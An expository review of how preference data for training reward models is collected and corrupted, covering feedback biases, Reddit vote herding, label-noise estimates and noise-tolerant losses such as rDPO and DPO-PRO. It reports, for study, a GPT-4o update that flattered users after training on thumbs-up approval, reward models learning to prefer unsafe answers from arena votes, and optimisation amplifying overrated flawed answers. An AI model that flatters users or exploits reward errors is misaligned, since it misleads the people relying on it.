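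Praise is also subject to selection bias. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examined WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a log from the site now called LMArena. In both, prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and users tended to praise a model for not refusing an improper request. In LMSYS, many of the praised answers were responses to attempts to bypass the model's safety rules.

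A user may also complain that a response lacks something they never asked for. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe, then says it should be vegan. That reply doesn't show that the recipe was bad. They used a model to filter real feedback, and it classified only 47.9% of the feedback as something that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. Peng and colleagues removed such personal wishes from their 948 test responses but describe no similar filter for the training data.

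In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) split each user reply into parts. They use a factual correction to change the model's default behaviour, since every good answer must satisfy it. They use a request for a kitchen analogy to train a separate component that determines when such an extra is appropriate, and they don't train on an unrelated request for a poem.

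### Using what the complaint says

A user's complaint often explains how to fix an answer, and a score from 1 to 4 loses that information. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had complained about, either with the complaint in view or from the original request alone, and trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the rewrites. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short conversations, training on rewrites made with the complaint in view gave higher scores in three of four comparisons and made no difference in the fourth. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, it gave lower scores in all four, in one case 31.8 instead of 51.7.

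Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that AI judges undervalue such feedback. They planted errors in good answers and had Gemini 3 Flash revise the answers with and without feedback. It fixed 95.6% of the errors with feedback and 86.3% without. When only the revision with feedback had fixed the error, a stronger Gemini model shown both versions preferred the corrected one just 54.6% of the time. On real conversations the figure was 34%, but for those the team's measure of whether a problem had been fixed agreed poorly with human checks.

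This casts some doubt on Liu and colleagues' scores, which came from GPT-4, but doesn't overturn them, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested revisions without training a model on them.

### Mixtures with shared ancestors

Developers usually combine public datasets. UltraFeedback supplied only 45% of the 749,702 pairs used to train Cui and colleagues' main reward model, and the rest came from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, HH-RLHF and OpenAI's comparisons of summaries. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared five datasets for DPO in *When Data Is the Algorithm* and found the Tulu 3 mixture best on average for both base models. They then selected pairs from all five to make a new mixture, UltraMix.

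These five datasets are less varied than they seem. The Tulu 3 mixture contains prompts from UltraFeedback, and so does ORPO, another of the five. Removing duplicates eliminates repeated prompts, but the datasets still share a judge. If GPT-4 favors long answers too much, adding a second dataset with GPT-4's labels makes that preference look better supported, whereas labels from independent judges might have offset it. Any test questions among the shared prompts also appear in every dataset that reuses those prompts.

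Researchers sometimes check preference datasets with reward models trained on the same data. Djuhera and colleagues verified the labels with FsfairX, a reward model whose training data included UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, so some of its agreement with those datasets may be memorization. Liu and colleagues used the same model to compare their rewritten answers.

The score error also spread this way. Zephyr's training pairs came from UltraFeedback and contained the error, and Argilla had to alert the Zephyr team separately. Correcting the original dataset did not fix copies that people had already downloaded or mixed into other datasets.

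## What voters reward besides quality

The false 10s in UltraFeedback were mistakes, but many other unwelcome labels come from voter bias. These labels accurately record what voters liked, such as jokes in reply to requests for legal advice.

A trainer can test whether voters favour particular traits, such as length or flattery, but this finds only the preferences the trainer thought to test. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) instead used software to propose candidate preferences. The study covered seven datasets, including HH-RLHF, PRISM, Community Alignment, LMArena votes and Reddit pairs from SHP-2, and excluded questions with one correct answer, such as those in mathematics and programming.

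### A list of tastes in three steps

The first step finds how paired answers differ. An embedding model turns each answer into 1,536 numbers that represent its content, and subtracting one answer's numbers from the other's represents the difference in a form people can't read. Movva and colleagues then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct this difference from a few active features. Theirs has 32 features per dataset, of which about four are active for a typical pair. A feature is positive if the first answer has more of some trait, negative if the second does, and zero if the trait doesn't separate them.

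This step ignores the votes, so it also shows which preferences a dataset can reveal. For example, if both answers to every prompt are polite, the votes can't show whether people like politeness, no matter how many there are.

In the second step, a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the difference in plain words, such as "refuses user's request". Another model uses that description to label 300 other pairs. If the labels don't correlate with the feature, the team drops it.

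The third step brings in the votes, with a regression for each feature:

P(first answer wins) = σ( α + β · z + γ · ℓ )

Here z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α is a constant. The length term matters because jokes tend to be short. If voters like long answers, jokes could look unpopular even among people who enjoy them. With length included, β estimates how much voters like jokes when the answers are equally long.

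The team reports each taste as the win rate of answers with more of the feature than their rival, minus the win rate of answers with less. An effect of −31 points therefore means that the answer with more of the feature wins about a third of the time.

To see how much the features miss, Movva and colleagues also fine-tuned an ordinary reward model on each dataset. On average, the features achieved about two thirds of that model's improvement over guessing. The share was 93% on LMArena but only 30% on HH-RLHF, so the crowdworkers who judged HH-RLHF evidently cared about things the features don't capture. The team also checked the features against written explanations that some Community Alignment annotators had given for their choices. About 60% of these explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

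### Five groups of judges

The table gives some of the effects, in percentage points.

| Judges | Raises the win rate | Lowers the win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena users | Headings, lists and bold type (+19) | Refusing (−31); disclaimers and noncommittal wording (−21) |
| Reddit voters | Anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance (+10); slang (+7) | A brief reply with no substance (−12) |
| HH-RLHF crowdworkers | A neutral tone without profanity (+14) | Uncertainty or deflection (−14); going along with violent or illegal requests (−14) |
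| PRISM participants | A neutral, formal tone (+9) | Declining to give an opinion on a controversial topic (−14) |
| Community Alignment annotators | Practical steps instead of advice about mindset (+17) | Prose instead of lists (−48); mentions of sustainability (−34) |

Each dataset has its own features, so to compare them directly the team wrote a common list of features and had a language model apply it to 10,000 pairs from each dataset. Answers that offered a flippant joke instead of advice did better on Reddit and LMArena but worse in HH-RLHF. LMArena users strongly favoured an informal tone, while PRISM's participants disliked it more than anything else on the list.

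Combining these datasets means training one reward model on opposite judgements. Cui and colleagues' main reward model, for example, was trained on both Stanford's Reddit pairs and HH-RLHF. The model can partly resolve the conflict by learning when jokes are welcome, if the prompts look different enough, but the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't account for the preferences coming from two groups of people.

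Annotators within a single dataset also disagree. Those in Community Alignment dislike prose very strongly on average, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them prefer paragraphs to lists. A reward model that gives each answer a single score will favor the majority's preference.

The 34-point penalty on sustainability in Community Alignment probably reflects annotators rejecting irrelevant advice. In one example, a user asks what to wear to a formal event, and the losing answer recommends renting or buying second-hand to protect the environment. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely reason for the penalty, since three quarters of the annotators describe themselves as politically left or centre. A reward model could still learn to mark down sustainability everywhere, including in answers to people who asked about it.

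LMArena users prefer headings and lists, the kind of style bias that Wang and colleagues had to control for when they tested WorldPM. The users' penalty on refusals is more worrying. In the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one chatbot had refused a toxic request and the other had complied, and users nearly always voted for the one that complied. Answers that avoided sexual roleplay also lost 14 points, even with every pair containing an explicit refusal removed.

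### Overruling a thousand votes

To test the effect of overruling these voters, Movva and colleagues ranked the LMArena pairs by the strength of the refusal feature, reversed the labels of the top 1,000, and trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama reward model on the resulting data.

The reward model trained on the original votes scored 8.9% on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing gives 25%. A score that far below chance means the model had learned to prefer unsafe answers. Training with the 1,000 labels reversed raised the score to 46.2% and changed accuracy on everything else by less than the margin of error. The two LMArena releases that supplied the votes together held about 240,000 before filtering, so a small share of the labels caused most of the model's poor performance on safety.

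The same change affects LMArena's chatbot rankings. When the team recalculated them with the 1,000 votes reversed, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points on the site's Elo scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

A reward model that scores 46.2% is still wrong more than half the time. The experiment was also small. The team trained no policy on the corrected reward model, and a larger reward model might respond differently to the correction, although one with 8 billion parameters predicted Community Alignment's votes no better than the small one did. A separate test on harmless requests would also have been useful, because correcting refusal labels made WildReward worse on them.

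Movva and colleagues acknowledge that the regressions show only correlation. Users may dislike refusals themselves or the lectures that often come with them. This distinction matters less to a trainer than to a psychologist, because a reward model will learn any feature that predicts the label, whether or not it caused the vote. The relabelling experiment provides stronger causal evidence, since the team changed only the labels and the model's behaviour changed with them.

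The plain-language descriptions are also approximate. In the Reddit data, the feature described as "provides long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote" raises the win rate by 29 points, while the one described as "provides detailed multi-sentence responses with explanations" lowers it by 10. The two features must differ in a way the descriptions don't capture. The team recommends reading the examples behind a description before acting on it.

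A trainer who reverses a vote of this kind is overriding the users' wishes rather than correcting an error, since the users got what they wanted. That is easy to defend for sexual content about a child and harder in other cases. One of the team's examples of an unsafe choice is a vote for a chatbot that played along with a request for an interview with a plane-crash survivor who has apparently eaten the other passengers. The other chatbot refused. Many people would agree with the voter, and reversing the label trains the reward model to favor refusing black comedy.

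### How a comment gets its score

Another problem with forum votes is that readers vote on whatever is visible, often after seeing how others have voted. Side-by-side comparisons mostly avoid this. LMArena, for example, shows a user both answers together. Few forum readers vote at all. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015) roughly estimates that 0.25% of Reddit's daily visitors vote on the items they view.

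A comment with a high early score may end up with a high final score because it is good or because the early score influenced later voters, and only an experiment can separate the two. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor ran one on a news site similar to Reddit and published it in 2013 as *Social influence bias*. They randomly assigned 101,281 comments to start with an extra upvote, an extra downvote or neither. The next person to see a comment with the extra upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it, as MIT News reported, and its final score was 25% higher on average. An extra downvote attracted more downvotes, but it also led other readers to upvote in sympathy, and the two effects cancelled out.

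The herding appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics or IT. Taylor (2013), in the *Science* paper on social influence bias, reports that the extra upvote brought in more voters without noticeably changing the kind of people who voted. Part of the effect must therefore have come from people changing their opinions.

In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) found different results on Reddit itself, where they cast random votes for several months. An upvote raised a post's final score by 11% on average but had no clear effect on a comment's average score. A downvote lowered a post's score by 5% and a comment's by 37%.

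The difference probably comes from how the sites order comments. The earlier site listed them by time, so a downvoted comment stayed where sympathetic readers could find it. Reddit ranks comments by score and at the time showed only the top 200 by default, so a downvote also hides the comment from people who might have offset the downvote. In preference pairs made from Reddit comments, undeserved early downvotes are probably a bigger problem than undeserved upvotes.

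Posting early also helps a comment get upvotes. Ye, Grogan and colleagues (2024), in *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation*, had GPT-4 rate 3.16 million comments from eleven Reddit communities on mental health on seven criteria, such as relevance and empathy. Comments from the first half hour were slightly worse than those from the next half hour, but earlier comments tended to get more upvotes. Early comments got even more upvotes than they would have if voters had arrived at a steady rate and picked at random from the comments already there.

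Votes and rated quality were almost unrelated, with a correlation of about 0.08. The top-voted comment on a post averaged 5.6 out of 10, about the same as a typical comment, while the comment GPT-4 rated highest averaged 7.8. That gap exaggerates the failure of voting, because the comment any judge rates highest will score well on that judge's own ratings, and GPT-4 may undervalue something that people in distress look for. But the weak correlation is a problem for projects such as LLUMI, which took highly rated comments from communities like these as its examples of good support. The timing result also supports the Stanford team's rule of accepting a pair only if the later comment won the vote.

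On Stack Exchange, voters also see the author's reputation. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram, 2019) estimates, without an experiment, how much this affects votes. Authors earn badges partly by luck, since an answer to a popular question attracts more votes, and that luck doesn't make their next answer any better. The paper uses only the part of an author's reputation that came from such luck to separate the effect of a badge from the effect of skill. Measured on a logarithmic scale, the estimated effect of gold badges, the rarest kind, on votes is 1.6 to 2.2 times what an ordinary regression suggests.

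A similar method suggested that an answer's place on the page matters up to 1.9 times as much as ordinary regression implies, and that early votes matter only about half as much. These two estimates are less certain because they assume that how quickly someone answers is unrelated to the answer's quality. Ye and colleagues' results cast doubt on that assumption, at least for Reddit.

Votes also influence which comparisons exist. In an experiment with 22,856 users, Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026, *Good Question!*) gave random upvotes to new questions on Stack Overflow, the programming site in the Stack Exchange network. The upvoted questions rose in the rankings and were more likely to receive an answer. A question needs at least two answers to supply a preference pair, so a dataset built from votes will over-represent questions that happened to get an early upvote.

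### Which distortions end up in the reward model?

Herding reverses a label only when the two comments' scores were already close. Suppose comment A would have ended with 16 points and comment B with 18. A 25% boost takes A to 20, so A wrongly beats B. If the trainer requires a twofold lead, as the Stanford team recommends, A would need a 125% boost to win. The 37% loss from a downvote isn't enough to create a twofold lead between equal comments. These are averages, and herding will have moved a few comments' scores much further, but the filter should remove most labels that depend on a single stray vote.

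The reward model's input also excludes the badge, the posting time and the position on the page. If those advantages fell on comments at random, they would only add noise to the labels. Voters' taste for jokes is different because the jokes are in the text, so the model can learn to reward them. But comments with the other advantages can also differ in their text. People who want to be first write short comments, and people with gold badges may share a way of writing. A model trained on the votes can then learn to reward those habits.

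Ranking by popularity also tends to put majority opinions at the top, as *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) points out in an audit of AI search on Reddit. A dissenting comment may have a low score because readers rejected it or because hardly anyone scrolled far enough to see it, and the label looks the same in both cases.

Votes also give no information about answers that nobody posted. *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (Rosset, Zheng and colleagues at Microsoft, 2023) reports that a reward model trained only on upvotes gave low scores to ChatGPT answers that people rated highly. The researchers kept the upvotes and added pairs of answers built from stated principles. For example, an answer to the question should rank above a good answer to a different question, and an answer written with relevant sources at hand should rank above one written without them. The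 resulting model had only 220 million parameters and agreed with human judges more often than GPT-4 did. The added pairs fill gaps in the votes, but they wouldn't remove a preference for jokes, since the upvotes stay in the training data.

### Approval as a reward

Rewarding user approval can make a model flatter users, confirm their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. This happened with an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, which OpenAI released on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began to withdraw on April 28.

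OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several changes in the GPT‑4o update, including a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. The company believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

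The update had passed its tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and later called that the wrong decision. Trials of this kind count thumbs-up clicks, among other things, so this one partly measured the same approval that the training had rewarded, and a model that had learned to please people was unlikely to fail it.

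The thumbs data is private, so nobody outside OpenAI can check how much of the flattery it caused. OpenAI also changed other things at the same time, including how the model uses its memory of past conversations. Its account is still relevant to open data because public chat logs contain the same kind of approval. In WildChat, too, a user who thanks a chatbot for agreeing with a bad plan looks satisfied. OpenAI still describes thumbs data as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

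### What voters know that annotators don't

Paid annotators also have preferences besides quality, some worse than a forum's. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers penalised uncertainty by 14 points, which could train a model to sound more certain than it should. Community Alignment's annotators favoured optimistic answers that left out criticism by 12 points, and traditional, cautious choices that respect authority by 17. Reddit voters, by contrast, favoured answers that dwell on harms and negative consequences. Movva and colleagues call this an anti-sycophantic preference, and it is close to what OpenAI's update lacked.

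The difference may come from who is voting. In HH-RLHF, PRISM, Community Alignment, LMArena and ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the person who asked the question judges the answer, whereas most voters on a forum are onlookers. If someone asks whether to lend money to an unreliable cousin, a warning may annoy the asker but please other readers. The evidence for this explanation is thin because it comes from one feature in one forum's data. Another possible explanation is that people who visit advice forums expect blunt answers.

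Voters can also know more than a paid annotator. Some voters on a programming question have had the same problem and tried the solution, while an annotator may have only a few minutes and no reason to run the code. The largest WorldPM model's gains on tests with checkable answers are consistent with this.

Stack Exchange records which answer the asker accepted separately from other users' votes. Askell et al. and Wang et al. both combined the two into one score. A trainer worried about flattery could instead keep them apart and look at questions where the asker accepted one answer but other users preferred another.

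## How many labels are wrong, and what wrong labels do to a model

Web labels contain mistakes as well as unwelcome tastes, and estimates of how many are wrong differ by a factor of more than thirty. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran five public datasets through Cleanlab, a program that flags a label when a classifier's prediction clearly contradicts it. Cleanlab flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety ratings, and 47.8% of those in the Reddit-based Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP).

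Other researchers count how often a reward model scores the rejected response above the chosen one. *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the pairs in a different order, and averaged their scores. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) scored 8,000 UltraFeedback pairs with a Skywork reward model. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collected similar figures from earlier papers, including one for SHP.

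| Dataset | Labels that Cleanlab flagged | Pairs in which a reward model prefers the rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 1.4% | – |
| HelpSteer | 3.6% | – |
| UltraFeedback | 6.1% | 22.9% |
| HH-RLHF | 39.0% | about 25% |
| SHP | 47.8% | 26.3% |

The three datasets at the top of the table rate each response separately. Pan and colleagues split those ratings into high and low, and a classifier can often predict from a response alone whether it is dangerous, for example. HH-RLHF and SHP only compare responses. The team seems to have turned each comparison into two examples, since its 321,600 HH-RLHF examples are twice the number of training pairs. The classifier must then predict whether a response won from that response alone. A good comment that lost to a better one looks mislabeled, and a figure near 50% mostly means that the classifier was guessing.

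A reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs limits how many of the labels can be random errors. If 47.8% of SHP's labels were wrong for reasons unrelated to the text, no model could agree with more than 52.2% of them. The Stanford team's own model agreed with 72–73%, so at most about 28% of the labels can be random errors. This limit doesn't apply to errors that follow a pattern, because a model can learn to predict those.

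### Disagreement without error

Gao and colleagues put the share of noisy preference pairs at 20–40%, and later papers repeat the figure. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), for example, cites it as the share of pairs that "may be corrupted or inconsistent". But the figure is based mostly on how often crowdworkers, AI judges or reward models disagreed with some reference judgement. When a reward model disagrees with Reddit voters about a quarter of the time, some of those disagreements are the model's mistakes rather than wrong labels.

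Two annotators also disagree more often than each of them errs, because they disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. If each mislabels a share e of the pairs, independently of the other, they disagree on 2e(1 − e) of them. Wang and colleagues cite reports that crowdworkers agree on only 60–70% of pairs. If their errors are independent, disagreement on the other 30–40% corresponds to an error rate of 18–28% for each annotator.

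A label that goes against the majority may also not be an error. If 60% of people prefer answer A, the other 40% give honest labels that favour the other answer. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels from a Bradley–Terry model, and 33.6% of them favoured the response with the lower score, although nobody had made a mistake. Real annotators often disagree too. Cho and colleagues used 10,461 comparisons from MultiPref, a dataset in which several people judge each pair. The annotators were unanimous on 42% of the pairs and divided on 46%, and on the remaining 12% most of them called a tie.

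Some labels are clearly wrong, though. In one HH-RLHF pair that Wang and colleagues reproduce, a user asks how to study for a test. The chosen response is "That's a tough one", and the rejected one is a paragraph of sensible advice. In another pair, either label would be reasonable because both responses only ask a would-be runner what kind of running plan they want.

To separate wrong labels from toss-ups, the team sorted validation pairs by how strongly the ten reward models supported the label, divided them into groups of 500, and had GPT-4 judge them again. GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the labels in the best-supported group, 54.4% in the group where the models had no clear preference, and 16.4% in the worst-supported group. HH-RLHF therefore seems to contain both wrong labels and many toss-ups. The toss-ups do less harm, since a reward model trained only on such pairs reached about 50%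 accuracy, while one trained on the worst-supported fifth did worse than guessing.

### Random flips weaken a preference but don't reverse it

Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and accidents reverse a share e of all labels, whatever the answers contain. A then wins in the data with probability

observed = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p)

With p = 0.9 and e = 0.2, that is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. A Bradley–Terry reward model learns a score gap equal to the log of the odds, so the gap between A and B falls from log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.20, to log(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05. A still scores higher. The same formula can be written as

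observed − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

so random flips pull every preference towards a tie, but never past it unless they reverse more than half of the labels.

A weaker preference takes more data to detect. The random error in an average of n labels is proportional to 1/√n. If randomly flipping a fraction e of the labels multiplies the signal by 1 − 2e, a trainer needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many pairs to detect the preference equally reliably.

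| Share of labels reversed | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs needed to replace one clean pair | 1.6 | 2.8 | 6.3 | 25 | 100 |

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) proves a bound that implies the same growth. For a simplified kind of policy with d parameters, and a loss that corrects for flipped labels, the error is at most proportional to √(d/n)/(1 − 2e). The simulation with 33.6% of labels wrong also fits this. Its policies improved with more comparisons along the same kind of curve as without noise, but theory predicts that the curve appears only with more data.

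By this rule, if 30% of WorldPM's 15 million forum pairs were reversed at random, the full set would be as useful as about 2.4 million clean pairs. Forum pairs cost almost nothing, so that is a good bargain, provided the errors are random.

### Concentrated errors can reverse it

Now suppose 90% of the pairs have no errors and the other 10% have their labels reversed 70% of the time. The overall error rate is only 7%. But in that 10%, a true preference of 0.9 appears as 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34, so the worse answer wins about two thirds of the comparisons. If the same errors were spread evenly over the dataset, 0.9 would appear as 0.84.

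More data makes this worse, because the reward model becomes more certain of the wrong order. *CleanRM* (2026) describes the general case with an error rate that can differ from example to example and by direction, since annotators may accept bad answers more often than they reject good ones. Ordinary training then minimises

(1 − ρ) × loss against the true label + ρ × loss against the wrong label

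where ρ is the error rate for that example. Once ρ is large, the second part dominates, and training fits the errors.

Overall accuracy barely shows the problem, since a reward model can get the bad tenth of the data entirely wrong and still score 90%. Similarly, the LMArena votes on refusals were a tiny share of all the votes but enough to make a reward model favour unsafe answers, although they reflected voters' taste rather than mistakes.

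### Why hard optimisation magnifies local errors

A policy trained against a reward model moves towards whatever answers score highest, including those the reward model overrates, so the errors it encounters are not a random sample.

Suppose 1% of a policy's answers contain a flaw that the reward model badly overrates, so that any flawed answer scores above all the others. A user who gets a single answer sees a flawed one 1% of the time. With best-of-N, the user sees a flawed answer whenever at least one of the N answers has the flaw, which happens 15% of the time with 16 answers and 92% of the time with 256.

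Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, because its optimal policy weights each answer's original probability by e^(r/β). If the flawed answers score 2 points above the rest and β is 0.5, each becomes about 55 times as likely relative to a normal answer, and the flawed answers' share rises from 1% to 36%. With β at 0.25, their share rises to 97%.

Evenly spread flips don't cause this, at least with enough data. They bring all the scores closer together, but best-of-N still picks the same answer, and a trainer can make up for the smaller gaps by lowering β.

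A large model trained on limited data can also memorise individual wrong labels. When Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on HH-RLHF, its validation accuracy peaked after about 4,500 steps and then fell, while its accuracy on the training pairs kept rising. Its peak accuracy was higher than that of noise-tolerant versions on the original validation labels, but not on labels that GPT-4 had checked. Part of its apparent advantage came from predicting the same mistakes as in the training data.

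### Experiments with injected flips

Gao and colleagues tested how much noise DPO can tolerate. They treated the scores of an 11-billion-parameter reward model as the truth, added errors to its preferences, and trained a 770-million-parameter policy to write summaries or chatbot replies. They measured how often the policy's answers scored higher after DPO than before.

Each additional 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when noise was below 30%, and by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Training still helped at 45% noise, but training on completely random labels made the policy slightly worse. These results match the formula reasonably well, since raising e from 10% to 15% weakens the signal by an eighth, while raising it from 40% to 45% cuts it in half.

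The team tried three kinds of error: flips at a constant rate, flips that are more common when two answers are close in quality, and random mistakes in the scores themselves. All three did similar harm at the same overall rate, so the team concludes that the kind of error doesn't matter, only the rate. But with all three kinds, in every comparison, the better answer is still more likely to win. The conclusion therefore doesn't cover the most dangerous kind of error, such as the bad tenth in the example above.

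*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on ratings of how much better one response is than the other. Without added noise, the model averaged 84.3% on RewardBench. Replacing half of the ratings with random ones lowered that to 75.7%, and replacing all of them lowered it to 53.2%. A random rating still favors the right response about half the time, so replacing half of the ratings is roughly equivalent to flipping 25% of them. Systematically shifting the ratings up or down the scale did little harm, with scores between 80.8% and 84.6%. This suggests that annotators who say "much better" when they mean "slightly better" do little harm, but it doesn't show the same for annotators who prefer the wrong answer.

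### Label smoothing and the unbiased correction

The simplest noise-tolerant loss is label smoothing, which treats every label as if it had a fixed chance e of being wrong:

smoothed loss = (1 − e) × loss(as labelled) + e × loss(reversed)

With e = 0.2, the loss on a single pair is lowest when the model gives the chosen response an 80% chance of winning, which corresponds to a score gap of about 1.39. Training stops widening the gap at that point, so smoothing makes extreme scores and memorisation less likely.

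However, smoothing weakens the preference a second time instead of undoing the flips. In the earlier example, flips turned 0.9 into 0.74, and smoothing with the correct e turns 0.74 into 0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26, or about 0.64. The score gap falls from 2.20 to 1.05 and then to 0.59.

Chowdhury and colleagues remove this bias by subtracting the reversed loss instead of adding it:

corrected loss = [ (1 − e) × loss(as labelled) − e × loss(reversed) ] / (1 − 2e)

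Averaged over many random flips, this equals the loss on clean labels. In the example, it recovers the original preference exactly: (0.8 × 0.74 − 0.2 × 0.26)/0.6 = 0.9. The team calls the method rDPO and reports that, with noisy labels, it beat plain DPO and label smoothing on film-review sentiment and HH-RLHF.

The correction assumes that every pair has the same chance of a flip and that the trainer knows what it is. In practice, the team tunes e on validation data. The guarantee also holds only for the average over flips, whereas a real dataset usually has one label per pair. This is a problem when a model can fit pairs one by one. With e = 0.2, the corrected loss on a pair keeps falling by about 0.33 for every extra point of score gap, even when the gap is already wide. Plain DPO's loss flattens once the gap is wide, and smoothing penalizes a gap that grows too wide, but the corrected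 loss keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in the label, even if the label is wrong.

That may be why results on datasets without injected flips are disappointing. Cao and colleagues trained two models on UltraFeedback prompts and measured their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Mistral-7B scored 28.5% with plain DPO, 29.7% with smoothing and 28.1% with the unbiased correction. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 40.8%, 41.3% and 37.3%, respectively. Smoothing can also make a model worse. When Cho and colleagues trained three models on unaltered UltraFeedback labels, the smoothed versions won only 41% to 49% of AlpacaEval comparisons with plain DPO.

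Wang and colleagues vary the smoothing from pair to pair by setting the chance that the label is right to σ(d), where d is the average score difference from their ten reward models. For the pair about studying for a test, d was −5.86, so the loss almost completely reverses the label. For the two questions about running, the chance is almost exactly one half, so the model learns that the responses are equally good.

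They then trained policies and had GPT-4-turbo compare their answers with those of a policy trained with ordinary RLHF. On 100 harmful prompts, the new policy won 69 comparisons, tied 24 and lost 7. On 100 ordinary prompts, it won 24, tied 60 and lost 16. These are good results, but the method requires training ten extra reward models, all on the labels they were meant to check.

### Preparing for the worst case

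Distributionally robust methods can be used without knowing the label error rate. They assume that the true preference is close to the recorded one, and train for the worst case within that range. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) introduce one such method, DPO-PRO, in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*. They apply it only to preference labels, on the grounds that prompts and responses are usually reliable.

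Let q be the recorded probability that answer A is better. DPO-PRO allows the true probability to differ from q by up to

√( ρ · q(1 − q) )

where ρ sets how cautious the trainer wants to be. If the model currently favours A, the loss uses the lowest allowed probability. If it favours B, the loss uses the highest. With ρ = 0.1 and q = 0.9, a model that favours A trains towards about 0.81. With q = 0.6, it trains towards 0.45, which pushes it back towards B, while a model that favours B trains towards 0.75. The model therefore settles on a tie. In effect, DPO-PRO ignores weak preferences and moderates strong ones.

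DPO-PRO requires q, the probability that one answer is preferred to the other. If q is 1, the allowed difference is zero and DPO-PRO becomes plain DPO, so a forum pair that records only which answer came out ahead gets no protection. Kim and colleagues suggest estimating q by asking an AI judge several times or by converting a reward model's scores.

The team trained a 3-billion-parameter Phi-3 model on UltraFeedback and mixed each preference with its opposite to simulate flips. The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's answer to the dataset's chosen one. Dr.DPO is an earlier robust method that also allows for unreliable prompts and responses.

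| Loss | No flips | 30% flips | 60% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 43.8% | 36.2% | 27.0% |
| Dr.DPO | 44.9% | 38.8% | 25.5% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 43.2% | 35.2% | 28.8% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 40.3% | 33.5% | 28.0% |

DPO-PRO did slightly worse than plain DPO when no labels were flipped and when 30% were. It did better only when 60% were flipped. Most labels are then wrong, so a method gains by learning less from them, but a trainer who expected that much noise would do better to reverse every label.

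DPO-PRO was more useful on a second task, in which the model writes rules for deciding which mothers in an Indian health programme should get a call from a health worker. An AI judge had compared each pair of rules ten times, so the labels showed how uncertain each preference was. With ρ = 0.3, DPO-PRO achieved 6% more of the programme's objective than plain DPO when no labels were deliberately flipped, and 3% more when 30% were. Plain DPO also improved when the team flipped labels, possibly because the flips kept it from overfitting 9,500 unreliable pairs.

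### Estimating whether each label is right

RE-PO, the method that Cao and colleagues propose, estimates which labels are wrong while it trains the policy. If the policy gives the labelled order a probability p, and the annotator is right a share η of the time, then the chance that the label is correct is

w = pη / [ pη + (1 − p)(1 − η) ]

For an annotator who is right 90% of the time, w is 0.99 if the policy gives the labelled order a 90% chance. If the policy gives that order a 10% chance, its estimate and the annotator's reliability cancel out, and w is 0.5. At 2%, w falls to 0.16, and training mostly pushes against the label. After each batch, RE-PO moves its estimate of the annotator's reliability towards the average w of their labels, then uses the new estimate for the next batch.

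This method assumes that an annotator is equally reliable on every kind of question and that the policy's preferences are already reasonable. Cao and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, the estimates converge to each annotator's true reliability. They acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could assign high confidence to wrong labels.

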